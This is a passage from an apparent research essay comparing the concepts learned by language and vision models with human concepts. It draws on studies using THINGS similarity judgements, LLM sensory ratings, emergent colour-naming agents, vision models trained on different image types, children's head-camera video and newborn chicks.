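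An earlier study of the human choices had produced 66 dimensions, so Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model. 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with some human dimension. That threshold is fairly lenient, since at 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Du and colleagues also used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories, such as animals, tools and furniture, with an accuracy of 83% for ChatGPT, 78% for Gemini and 87% for people. When they applied the method to random vectors, they could make no sense of the resulting dimensions, so the method alone doesn't create meaningful ones.

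ChatGPT had no counterpart to human dimensions such as "red", "white" and "tubular". It made other, finer distinctions, separating livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks. Some of the difference in colour comes from the test. People judged one photograph of each object, while ChatGPT received a general definition of it. As *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* points out, the apple in the photograph might be red when other apples are green. When Du and colleagues gave another language model, Llama 3.1, descriptions of the individual pictures, dimensions for colour and spatial layout appeared.

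Du and colleagues also matched the dimensions to brain scans of people looking at photographs. Gemini's dimensions did about 85% as well as the human ones on one measure, and ChatGPT's about 60%. But the scans used other photographs, and the researchers estimated the dimensions for these using CLIP, which had learned from captioned images. Some of the match may therefore be due to CLIP.

### What "naturally" can mean

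Du and colleagues use "naturally" to mean that nobody trained the models on the odd-one-out task or built the categories into them. That makes the result interesting, but it doesn't show that the categories arose without human concepts, which were present in both the training text and the test. A dictionary definition usually begins with the broader category a thing belongs to, so a definition of "banjo" will probably say that it is a musical instrument. ChatGPT was given definitions, not pictures, yet its dimensions sorted the objects into categories better than Gemini's did, as one would expect if the definitions already named many of the categories.

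In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 openly available models the names of 128 THINGS objects, without definitions, and asked which of two objects was more similar to a third. They compared the resulting structure with the human one and looked for what made some models more human-like. Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of requests and suitable answers, was among the strongest predictors. The number of parameters and training on images had little influence.

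This fits poorly with the idea that scale alone makes models' concepts more human-like. Instruction tuning may add human structure, since people write or select much of the training material. Or tuned models may answer the question more reliably and so reveal structure they already had. The experiment can't easily distinguish these explanations, because Studdiford and colleagues inferred the models' concepts from their answers.

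In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used LLaMA3-70B's internal representations to predict people's choices on the THINGS triplets. They gave the model a few descriptions, each paired with the word it described, then a new description, and recorded the representation from which the model produced the missing word. For comparison, they also made predictions with FastText, an older method that learns one fixed representation per word from the words around it, and with a set of vectors for separate word senses.

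| Basis of the prediction | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3% |
| FastText | 43.5% |
| Word-sense vectors | 49.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 52.4% |
| Ceiling, given how much people disagree | about 67% |

LLaMA3-70B scored 19 percentage points above chance and FastText scored 10 points above it, so much simpler statistics about which words people use together were enough for about half of the large model's success. Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge "purely from language prediction without real-world grounding". These results support the indirect path, in which people's writing is enough to convey much of the structure of their concepts. They don't show whether a learner without that writing would find the same structure.

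Du and colleagues provide a little evidence on that point. They ran the same analysis on SimCLR, an image network trained without labels or captions, and found that most of its dimensions were visual and only a few were about what things are. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, made networks more human-like by training them partly on brain recordings from people looking at pictures. This raised agreement with people's THINGS choices from 43.7% to 49.9%. One of the networks was CLIP, which had already learned from human captions, so the gain doesn't show how much photographs alone leave out.

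Researchers also dispute whether a model's answers reflect one underlying set of concepts. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the structure of 30 concepts from lists of their features and again from similarity choices, and found that the two estimates were consistent for people but not for language models. The models in that study are now old, but later work points the same way. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people's similarity ratings of words correlated at 0.73 with distances based on other people's judgements of pictures. GPT-4o's ratings of words and pictures correlated with each other at only 0.48 and 0.53 on two sets of pictures. Du and colleagues found that the similarities in Qwen2-VL's answers correlated at 0.70 with people's, while those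 in its internal image features correlated at only 0.42. A model can therefore give human-like answers to one kind of question without having a human-like structure throughout.

### Colour, pitch and taste from text

People constantly write about objects' uses and names, but it is less obvious that text should convey how things look, sound or taste. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models rated the similarity of two stimuli from written specifications. For colours, these were hex codes, six-character codes that set a pixel's red, green and blue light. Marjieh and colleagues averaged ten ratings per pair and compared the averages with human data.

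| Judgement | Stimuli | Best correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

The models' ratings often had a recognisably human structure. For pitch, similarity fell as tones moved apart but rose sharply at 12 semitones, the octave, as it does for Western listeners. For colour, the ratings formed the familiar colour wheel. Marjieh and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound on how much about perception can be extracted from language, since a better model might extract more.

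The bound is less secure where the specification contains some of the answer. The three highest correlations are for pitch, loudness and colour, which can all be written as numbers. A model needs no knowledge of hearing to work out that 71 decibels is closer to 72 than to 74. Hex codes also reflect human vision, because engineers designed screens around the three types of colour receptor in the human eye. The spectrum of light is a line with violet and red at opposite ends, but people see a wheel on which purple joins them. Part of this wheel is already present in the codes: pure red is FF0000, and one code for purple is A020F0, in which the first two characters stand for 160 units of red out of 255. Human influence can therefore enter through the input format even if the model has never read a sentence about colour.

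The octave is harder to explain by format, because two tones an octave apart have very different frequencies. But people have written a great deal about octaves, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic relations when Marjieh and colleagues asked it to explain its pitch ratings. Its human-like judgement may come from writing about music theory rather than from anything resembling hearing.

In a second experiment, Marjieh and colleagues asked models and people to name 330 colours in English or Russian, choosing from 15 names. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 divided the blues differently in the two languages, and because it was given the same hex codes in both, the codes can't explain the difference. In Russian, its most common answer was *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers.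 At least for the borders between colour categories, the model was following the speakers of each language, though not exactly. In English, "turquoise" was its most common answer for 46 colours, but people's for only 15.

### What people leave out of their writing

If a model learns about perception from text, it should know most about what people often express in words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measure properties that aren't directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measure how much they experience it through actions of a particular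 body part, such as the legs or torso. Two OpenAI models and two Google models rated the same words under closely matching instructions.

Xu, Peng and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. GPT-4 met this standard on all seven non-sensory scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales. The other three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini) met it in nine of their 21 non-sensory comparisons and in none of their sensory or movement comparisons. The researchers also compared how words were arranged relative to one another. On this measure, the OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but much worse on movement. The Google models did much worse on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, and no worse on movement than on the sensory scales.

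*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the models' correlations with people on individual scales. On pleasantness, the correlations were above 0.90 for both OpenAI models. On actions of the foot or leg, they were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. Writers often show whether they like flowers, but they rarely mention what their legs do around flowers. Text seems to record people's reactions more fully than the bodily experience they take for granted.

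Pleasantness and excitement are among the scales on which models match human judgements best. These scales measure human responses, so a model has to learn about them from people. A camera pointed at a flower records its colour and shape, but not whether people find it pleasant. Not every non-sensory scale measures human responses, since one of them is size.

GPT-4 was much closer to people than GPT-3.5 on the visual scale (0.76 against 0.27), and it improved most on the scales related to vision. Xu, Peng and colleagues connect this with its training on images, though they acknowledge that the two models may differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the average of the other models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch or taste (both 0.16), and Studdiford and colleagues found that training on images had little influence.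 A general improvement in reading and following instructions is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as training on images. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models also gave more human-like ratings of how strongly people experience things through each sense.

### Published answers in the training data

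Xu, Peng and colleagues took their human ratings from two published tables, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. Either table might be in the training data of a model trained on the web, so the model could match the human rating for "flower" by recalling it. The test would then measure the model's memory rather than its concepts. The researchers validated the models' ratings with techniques from research on human participants, but those techniques weren't designed to detect recall.

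A further problem is that the two kinds of feature come from different tables, with all seven non-sensory scales from Glasgow and all eleven scales for the senses and movement from Lancaster. Psychologists have published ratings of pleasantness and concreteness for decades, so a model's training data may contain many more copies of these than of ratings for the torso. This could produce some of the decline even if text described bodily experience perfectly well. Wholesale memorisation is unlikely, though, because a model that had memorised both tables would have matched people on every scale.

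The ratings of pitch and consonants that Marjieh and colleagues used avoid the problem because they were new and, by their account, weren't in the models' training data. GPT-4 therefore couldn't have recalled them, but its correlation with people was still 0.92 for pitch and 0.57 for consonants, while the agreement between two halves of the human ratings was 0.90 and 0.46. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, but 25 tones make 300 pairs, so the examples revealed only about 1% of the answers for pitch. The colour data were older, and a model might have read about them, though converting the original wavelengths to hex codes would have made them harder to recall.

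For THINGS, recall of individual answers seems less likely, since there are millions of them. The definitions are a more obvious problem, because they came from WordNet, Wikipedia and Google and were probably in ChatGPT's training data in some form. Researchers also now deliberately train models on the human choices. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a model trained on THINGS choices agreed with people on 61.7% of test triplets, close to the ceiling of 66.7%, and the researchers used it to teach other image models. If a model learned from these choices, directly or through another model, a high score on THINGS isn't evidence that its human-like concepts emerged by themselves.

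Ruling out recall makes these experiments better measures of what models have learned about people's concepts. Human writing can still influence the results, because a model can derive a new answer from other things people wrote.

### Colour names without human language

Language models can be compared with people who are blind from birth. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represent colours and respond to them much as sighted people do. Marjieh and colleagues draw the same comparison with their own results. Someone who has never seen red can still learn from conversation that it is closer to orange than to green. So a learner who lacks a sense can still learn indirectly how its perceptions relate to one another. The comparison isn't exact, because blind people have human brains and other senses, and Xu, Peng and colleagues note that touch can provide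 some of the same information as sight. But blind people and language models both depend on sighted speakers for their knowledge of colour, since there would be no talk about colour to learn from if nobody had ever seen it.

The opposite experiment gives artificial agents colours but no human words. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained neural networks to play a game in which they had to communicate about colours well enough to tell them apart. They compared the resulting naming systems with human languages on two measures, complexity and accuracy. Languages could range from a single word for all colours, which would be simple but useless, to a word for each shade, which would be accurate but very complex. An efficient system is as accurate as possible for its complexity.

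Suppose there are eight equally common shades in a row, numbered 1 to 8, and two words. One language uses the first word for shades 1 to 4 and the second for 5 to 8. A listener who guesses the middle of the group a word names will be wrong by one step on average. Another language uses one word for the odd-numbered shades and the other for the even-numbered shades. This language is just as complex, because each word still covers half of the shades, but the average error is two steps, so the first language is more efficient.

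The networks' naming systems had a balance of accuracy and complexity very similar to that of human languages. Chaabouni and colleagues found that this depended on the agents using discrete symbols, as people do with words. They concluded that efficient colour categories don't require human biology. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues had also found, in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020), that two agents learning by reward could reach a nearly optimal balance.

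Human influence can still reach the agents through the way colours are represented. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, a later study of a similar game, used CIELAB, a coordinate system designed so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. An agent that groups nearby points in CIELAB is grouping colours that look alike to humans, even if it has never encountered a human word. The study also took the frequency of each colour and the amount of noise from earlier research on human colour naming. If Chaabouni and colleagues also represented colours in CIELAB, their agents received information about human colour perception even though the experiment removed human language.

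That would weaken any claim about where the agents drew the borders between colours. It would matter less for the finding about discrete symbols if agents with and without them received colours in the same form, because the colour space then couldn't explain the difference between the two groups.

*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports colour categories in a network that had learned to recognise objects but had never learned colour names. This makes it less likely that colour categories depend on colour words, though the network still learned from people's object categories.

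Efficiency alone can't determine where the borders between colour categories fall. On a perfectly even colour wheel, all the borders could shift round by the same amount without changing complexity or accuracy. Something else has to fix their position, such as unevenness in how eyes respond to light, the colours that matter in a particular place, or the history of a language. This is why Russian and English could both be efficient while dividing the blues differently. The best-supported similarity between the agents and people is that both use a limited vocabulary to group neighbouring colours efficiently. The demands of communication may therefore explain this similarity, since any speakers with few words and many colours would face those demands, whatever data they had learned from.

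## Vision models trained on photographs, satellite images, cells and head-camera video

Self-supervised vision models need no captions or labels, so researchers can change the images a model is trained on and keep the rest of its training the same. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of one model from scratch, one on photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. They compared each copy with recordings of people's brain activity.

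### Three copies of one model

The model was a version of DINOv3 with 300 million parameters. Each copy trained for the same number of steps on 10 million images. The photographs came from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. The satellite images were in ordinary colour, and each pixel covered 0.6 metres of ground. The cell images came from fluorescence microscopes, which record structures such as the nucleus and the mitochondria in separate channels.

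Raugel and colleagues used two existing sets of brain recordings. In one, eight people each looked at 10,000 photographs of natural scenes during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where the brain responds. In the other, four people looked at 22,500 photographs of the THINGS objects during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows when it responds. Their main measure, the encoding score, is how well a linear function of the model's activity predicts the brain's activity. They used two further measures to test whether the model and the brain process images in the same order. The spatial score is high if the model's early layers best predict regions close to V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and its later layers best predict regions further away. The temporal score is high if early layers best predict early responses.

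Training raised all three scores for all three kinds of image. The model trained on photographs scored highest on each, and it predicted most brain regions, from V1 to parts of the prefrontal cortex, better than the other two did. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs resemble what human brains normally see. They also conclude that satellite and cell images are enough for partial convergence in early visual areas, because all three kinds of image share low-level statistics. For instance, a coastline, the edge of a table and the outline of a cell are all continuous boundaries between regions of different brightness. But the photograph-trained model was also better in V1, so either the three kinds of image only partly share these statistics or something else made the other two models worse there.

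The scores are small in absolute terms. In the largest DINOv3 model, which was trained on 1.7 billion photographs, the encoding score averaged over the brain rose from 0.03 to 0.09 with training, though it reached 0.45 at the best-predicted point. Similarity to early visual areas appeared early in training, while similarity to the prefrontal cortex took much longer to develop. The first features to appear may therefore be ones that a model can learn from almost any collection of images.

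### Brain responses to photographs only

In both sets of recordings, people looked only at photographs. The photograph-trained model had seen this kind of image in training, but the satellite and cell models had not. A dog one metre long is less than two pixels long in the satellite images, so the satellite model could not learn what dogs look like. The cell model learned from images whose channels represent parts of a cell instead of red, green and blue.

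A low score could therefore mean that a model represents the world differently from humans, or only that its features don't distinguish photographs very well. Raugel and colleagues fitted the linear function separately for each model, which corrects for features being arranged differently from the brain but can't recover distinctions that the features don't contain. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence against the world explanation.

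The missing control is a set of brain responses to satellite and cell images, which would let researchers test every model on every kind of image. The encoding scores below are made up to show two possible results, both of which would fit what Raugel and colleagues found with photographs.

| Possible result | Training images | Score on responses to photographs | Score on responses to satellite images |
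|---|---|---|---|
| Each model does best on its own kind of image | Photographs | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| | Satellite images | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| The photograph model does best on both | Photographs | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| | Satellite images | 0.06 | 0.05 |

If each model did best on its own kind of image, the advantage of photographs would be largely due to the choice of test. If the photograph model did best on both, people would seem to see satellite images using features they learned from everyday vision, and models would learn those features better from photographs.

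Researchers running such a test would have to choose the best layer separately for each kind of image. Otherwise, a model might appear to fail on satellite images only because they were looking at the wrong layer. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* found that the network layer that best matched a neuron in V4, an intermediate visual area, often differed between natural and synthetic images.

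Even the full set of comparisons wouldn't separate the world's influence from people's. People take photographs, but photographs also differ from satellite images in content, viewpoint and scale. Whether our concepts come from the world or from people, a model trained on photographs should resemble people more than one trained on satellite images. The reason could be that photographs show streets and animals from eye level instead of only rooftops, or that people chose what to photograph. Satellite images also contain human influence, since many show roads, fields and buildings.

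The cell model's improvement is more informative than its lower final score. Training on 10 million pictures of cells, which nobody arranged to look like streets, made a network better at predicting how human brains respond to photographs. This supports the view that some visual features are useful to almost any system that learns from images. It doesn't show the same for concepts such as "dog", because an encoding score can rise when a network learns only about edges and textures.

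### Untrained networks as a baseline

Some of the similarity between vision networks and the brain exists before training. An untrained network has random weights, so any similarity comes from its architecture, the test images or the method of comparison. Convolutional networks, an older family of vision models, apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Even random filters respond to local contrast, as cells in early visual areas do.

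In *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016), an untrained network matched V1 better than one trained to recognise objects, but matched higher visual areas less well. In a small comparison, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network again matched V1 better, with a correlation of 0.053 against 0.022 for a conventionally trained one. Both correlations are very low, and the trained network had learned from CIFAR-10, a simple collection of labelled pictures, so the result may not hold for large models.

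*A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) also found that untrained networks were competitive with trained ones at matching early visual areas. The untrained networks hardly distinguished the objects, but the tiny differences they produced were consistent with the brain's, and fitting a function to the brain data amplified them. A flexible comparison can therefore make a network look more brain-like than its own representation suggests.

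This makes the partial convergence that Raugel and colleagues report in early visual areas harder to interpret, because learning matters least there. Two facts still suggest that learning contributed to it. First, training on satellite and cell images raised the scores above the untrained level, so architecture can't explain all of the similarity. Second, DINOv3 is a transformer, and *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that transformers match the brain less well than convolutional networks before training and depend more on what they learn.

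Trained networks clearly match brain activity better than untrained ones in the regions that respond to whole objects. Konkle and Alvarez found this in the anterior occipito-temporal cortex, which lies far along the brain's pathway for recognising things. If a network shares human concepts because of what it learned, the evidence should appear more in these regions and in people's behaviour than in V1.

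### Training without labels

Konkle and Alvarez tested whether a vision model needs human categories to become brain-like. They trained a convolutional network to represent five altered views of one photograph similarly to each other and differently from other photographs. They compared it with a network of the same design that learned the 1,000 ImageNet labels from the same pictures.

The label-free network grouped photographs by category to some extent. When the researchers guessed each picture's label from its 200 nearest neighbours, they were right 37% of the time, compared with 59% for the label-trained network and 3.5% for an untrained one. But the label-free network matched brain responses about as well as the label-trained one. The table shows how much of the explainable variation in brain responses each network accounted for on two sets of pictures, one of eight items at five orientations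 and the other of 72 everyday objects.

| Brain region | Eight items, no labels | Eight items, labels | 72 objects, no labels | 72 objects, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | 88% | 82% | 74% | 65% |
| Posterior occipito-temporal cortex | 84% | 91% | 47% | 41% |
| Anterior occipito-temporal cortex | 94% | 87% | 32% | 28% |

Labels therefore seem unnecessary for the similarity that current networks achieve. But they may still matter for what neither network captured, which was more than two thirds of the variation among everyday objects in the anterior region. The label-trained network also did better in that region on the eight rotated items under a stricter comparison that didn't reweight the network's features.

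In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle found that units specialised for faces, bodies, scenes and written words also appear in networks trained without labels. Disabling these units selectively impaired recognition. The units for words show that removing labels doesn't remove human categories from the data. Writing looks different from everything else in a photograph because people designed it, so a network can find it in pictures of shop signs without labels.

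### Changing the photographs

Konkle and Alvarez next trained label-free networks on two collections of object photographs, on scenes, on faces, and on mixtures of all three. The networks matched the brain almost equally well, except that the one trained only on faces did much worse on the eight rotated items. On the 72 everyday objects, even the face-trained network matched the anterior region as well as one trained on ImageNet.

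This result is surprising if brain similarity measures shared concepts, because a network that has seen only faces can hardly have learned what a kettle is. It may have learned general features of shape and texture that also happen to separate kettles from hammers. The encoding scores of the three copies of DINOv3 may likewise depend more on general visual features than on knowledge of particular things.

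Changing the photographs may have had only a small effect, despite the clear advantage of photographs over satellite and cell images, because all the collections that Konkle and Alvarez used consisted of photographs people had taken from close to the ground. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), a large comparison by Conwell and colleagues (2024) found that the variety of a model's "visual diet" affected its match with the brain more consistently than anything else. The only one of Konkle and Alvarez's collections that did badly was a collection of faces, which is much less varied than the others. Variety could matter under either explanation, since a more varied collection covers more of the world and also more of what people photograph.

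*Only Brains Align with Brains* also mentions a study of video models by Sartzetaki and colleagues, which found that training on meaningful categories was important for matching higher visual regions of the brain. So the finding that labels don't matter may depend on which models are tested and how their match to the brain is measured.

### Choices between objects

Brain scores are an indirect way to look for concepts. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used the THINGS odd-one-out choices instead. For each set of three pictures, they paired the two with the most similar representations in the model and checked whether people had picked the third as the odd one out.

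A model's size, architecture and accuracy on ImageNet made almost no difference to how well it agreed with people. The correlation between accuracy and agreement was only 0.10. The training objective mattered much more. Networks of the same design, trained on the same images, differed substantially depending on their objective, even when none used labels. Models that learned to tell views of one picture from views of others agreed with people more than models that only learned to match views. Those that learned to reassemble shuffled pieces or detect rotation agreed much less. Engineers choose these objectives, so people still influence a model through the design of its training task even when it learns without labels.

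The models that agreed best with people were those trained on captioned images and one trained on JFT-3B, a huge private collection of labeled images. After Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted each model with a linear transformation fitted to other human choices, these models matched human choices 60–61.5% of the time, where chance is 33% and the ceiling is about 67%. The JFT model did as well as the captioned ones, so captions aren't essential. But all of these models had both human annotation and far more varied images than ImageNet provides, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made the difference. Models trained on captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images reached similar agreement, so more data of the same kind didn't help much.

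Even models trained only on ImageNet represented food and animals fairly well, but they did badly on objects connected with sport or royalty. A tennis racket and a football look different but belong together because of what people do with them, and separate images of them would do little to teach a network to group them. Models trained with captions or on very large labelled collections did much better on sport. We would expect this pattern if some human concepts come from how things look and others from human practices.

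Training models on categories chosen for their importance to people didn't bring them closer to people in this test. *An ecologically motivated image dataset* describes ecoset, a collection of more than 1.5 million images from 565 categories that are concrete and often named by people. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models trained on ecoset agreed less with human choices than models trained on ImageNet did, although ImageNet's categories include 90 breeds of dog.

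### What most vision models share

In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) split the similarities in each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions, such as "animal" or a particular texture. They measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models and called the recurring ones universal.

People who labelled a sample of the dimensions could make no sense of 78% of the least universal ones, compared with 4% of the most universal. They judged 80% of the most universal dimensions to be at least partly about what things are, not only how they look. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices correctly 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half. So the dimensions that models share tend to be ones people would recognise as concepts.

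The researchers then looked for a cause by comparing models that differed in one respect. A larger set of training images made no difference. Nine models were trained on the same collection of captioned photographs, some using the captions, some only the images and some both. The dimensions of the caption-only models were slightly less universal than those of the rest, but with so few models this could easily be chance. The training task mattered among 25 networks with the same design and training images. Dimensions were most universal in the networks that learned to classify objects or scenes, and least universal in one that learned to remove noise from images.

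Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions may reflect the visual world itself. Their best evidence is that models with more universal dimensions predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex more accurately, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. Macaques don't learn human language, so language can't be the reason their brains resemble the networks. The reason could be a shared visual world, or it could be the common ancestry of monkeys and people if the networks picked up human ways of seeing from photographs.

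The sample of models limits the conclusion. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that it is "biased toward systems suited to tasks that humans find useful". Most of the models learned from photographs that people had taken, so a dimension could also recur because photographers share interests.

The shared part may also be small. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the human brain. Ten dimensions are enough to separate animals from furniture but probably not spaniels from terriers. The agreement between image and language models was similarly coarse.

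### Video from children's head cameras

A camera worn on a child's head records whatever is in front of the child, rather than scenes a photographer chose. The footage includes blurred floors, the backs of chairs and long stretches when nothing happens. In the best-known collection, SAYCam, three children from different families, called S, A and Y, wore cameras for one or two hours a week from about six months old until they were between two and two and a half.

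Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained self-supervised networks on this video without its sound. They tested the networks on seven classification tasks and two tasks of outlining objects. The classification tasks included naming things in child S's own video, recognising objects against new backgrounds, distinguishing kinds of places and sorting ImageNet photographs. They kept the networks fixed and either compared representations directly or trained a single layer to read out the answers. They expressed each result as a percentage of the score achieved by the same kind of network trained on all of ImageNet, also without labels.

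| Training images | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Head cameras worn by adults, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6% |

The comparison with YouTube clips is the closest to the experiment suggested earlier, which would compare composed pictures with automatic ones. People chose what to film in the clips, which are also much more varied, but training on them gave an advantage of only about five percentage points over training on a similar amount of video from child S. The standard errors are around seven or eight points, so the real difference might be larger or close to zero. Orhan and Lake note that the collections differ in too many ways to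 isolate the cause of any difference in results. Still, training on the child's head-camera video, which nobody composed, produced most of the performance on these tasks that training on the clips did.

A readout layer, like a linear probe, learns human categories from labelled examples, so a high score doesn't show that the network itself groups cats together. Orhan and Lake also offer some evidence on grouping. They averaged the representations of the pictures in each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and plotted the averages for the network trained on child S. Related classes tended to appear together, with dogs in one area and birds, insects, vehicles, food and clothing in others. An untrained network showed little or none of this structure.

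The network's closest matches for individual photographs were also often related in meaning. For a picture of an elephant, its wrong matches included dogs, primates and other mammals, while an untrained network mostly retrieved pictures with similar colours. The trained network learned this grouping from a few hundred hours of video of ordinary life, without captions, labels or professional framing. This makes it better evidence for the world explanation than the same grouping in a model trained on web photographs.

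The head-camera networks focused less on the main object and more on its background than networks trained on ImageNet did. The lack of a photographer's framing might explain this, but Orhan and Lake found that networks trained on small parts of ImageNet, whose pictures people had composed, were also less focused on objects. They suggest that a network learns to ignore the background only after it has been trained on objects against many different backgrounds. If so, the difference is due more to the video's lack of variety than to its lack of composition.

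More data or better use of it might close some of the gap. The combined video amounts to only about 40 days of a child's waking life, and Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic amount would be about a hundred times larger. Their networks also learned from separate frames, without using motion. According to *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024), models that learn from video form more robust representations of objects than models that learn from still frames of the same recordings.

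There is less evidence that head-camera models match the brain. Konkle and Alvarez found that a model trained on SAYCam didn't explain any more of the missing variation in brain responses to everyday objects. They also report that Zhuang and colleagues found SAYCam models somewhat worse at predicting activity in monkeys' visual areas, though most of the match remained.

BabyView, a larger collection described in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), could settle some of these questions. It contains more than 800 hours of higher-resolution video from 31 children between 6 and 30 months old, so researchers can test whether models learn a category regardless of which child's home the video comes from. Models trained on video from each of the three SAYCam children gave similar results, but three homes are too few to represent the range of places where children live.

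### Human influence in a child's view

Head-camera video has no photographer choosing the shots, but human concepts can still enter the data in several other ways. Most obviously, children spend much of their time in rooms full of things that people made. Cups resemble one another because their makers had the concept of a cup and wanted something to drink from. A network can discover cups from pixels alone, without words or labels, but the regularity it finds still comes from a human concept. Dogs and trees are better test cases, although a small child may meet many animals as toys or drawings.

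The child also controls what the camera records. Orhan and Lake point out that their networks learned passively from images that the child had already organised by looking, moving and picking things up. A child uses a human brain when she turns towards a face or holds a toy in front of her eyes, so a camera on a cat in the same house would record something quite different. *EgoBabyVLM* mentions 143 hours of earlier recordings in which infants' views shifted from faces to hands as the infants grew.

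Adults also influenced the recordings by deciding when to switch the camera on. However, SAYCam's organisers encouraged families to record one hour a week at a fixed time and another at a random time, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025). This limits how far parents could select interesting moments. Engineers then chose an ordinary colour format and a training task that treats two crops of one frame as the same thing.

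Parents' speech is the easiest of these influences to control. Orhan and Lake left it out, so it can't have given their networks any categories directly, although it must have affected where the child looked. Other projects include it. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* uses child S's recordings to study how a learner could connect words with the things they refer to, and *EgoBabyVLM* trains vision-language models on BabyView. These are useful models of how children learn to talk, but they show less clearly than silent video where concepts come from, because a parent's words act much like labels and could supply the categories directly.

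### Newborn chicks

Experiments with newborn chicks go further, because the learner isn't human and the researchers control everything it sees. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone for two weeks in chambers with display screens on two walls. During the first part of this period, they saw only one object, a virtual one shown from a limited range of angles. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see, so the researchers could later show this object on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the other, and measure where each chick spent its time.

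In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), the chicks chose the familiar object 79% of the time when they saw it from an angle they knew and 69% of the time when they saw it from a new one, compared with 50% expected by chance. An object can look very different from a new angle, and two different objects can look alike, so the chicks must have represented something that stays the same as the view changes, rather than simply matching images.

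To give networks the same experience, the researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what an agent would see as it moved around inside. They used these images, without labels, to train separate convolutional networks for each of two objects and two ranges of angles. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. They needed images of only one object, whereas most vision models learn from thousands or millions of pictures, according to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

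People still designed the object and the chamber and chose the networks' training task. But the chicks had never been exposed to human categories, photographs or collections of household goods, and they came to treat different views of the object as one object. This is good evidence that the idea of a lasting object, which most other visual concepts depend on, doesn't require human data. It doesn't show that experience alone is enough, since evolution has already shaped chicks' brains before they hatch, and convolutional networks have useful assumptions about images built into their design. A chamber with one object in it also can't show whether a chick or a network would sort many objects into the groups that people use.

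## AlphaZero and human chess concepts

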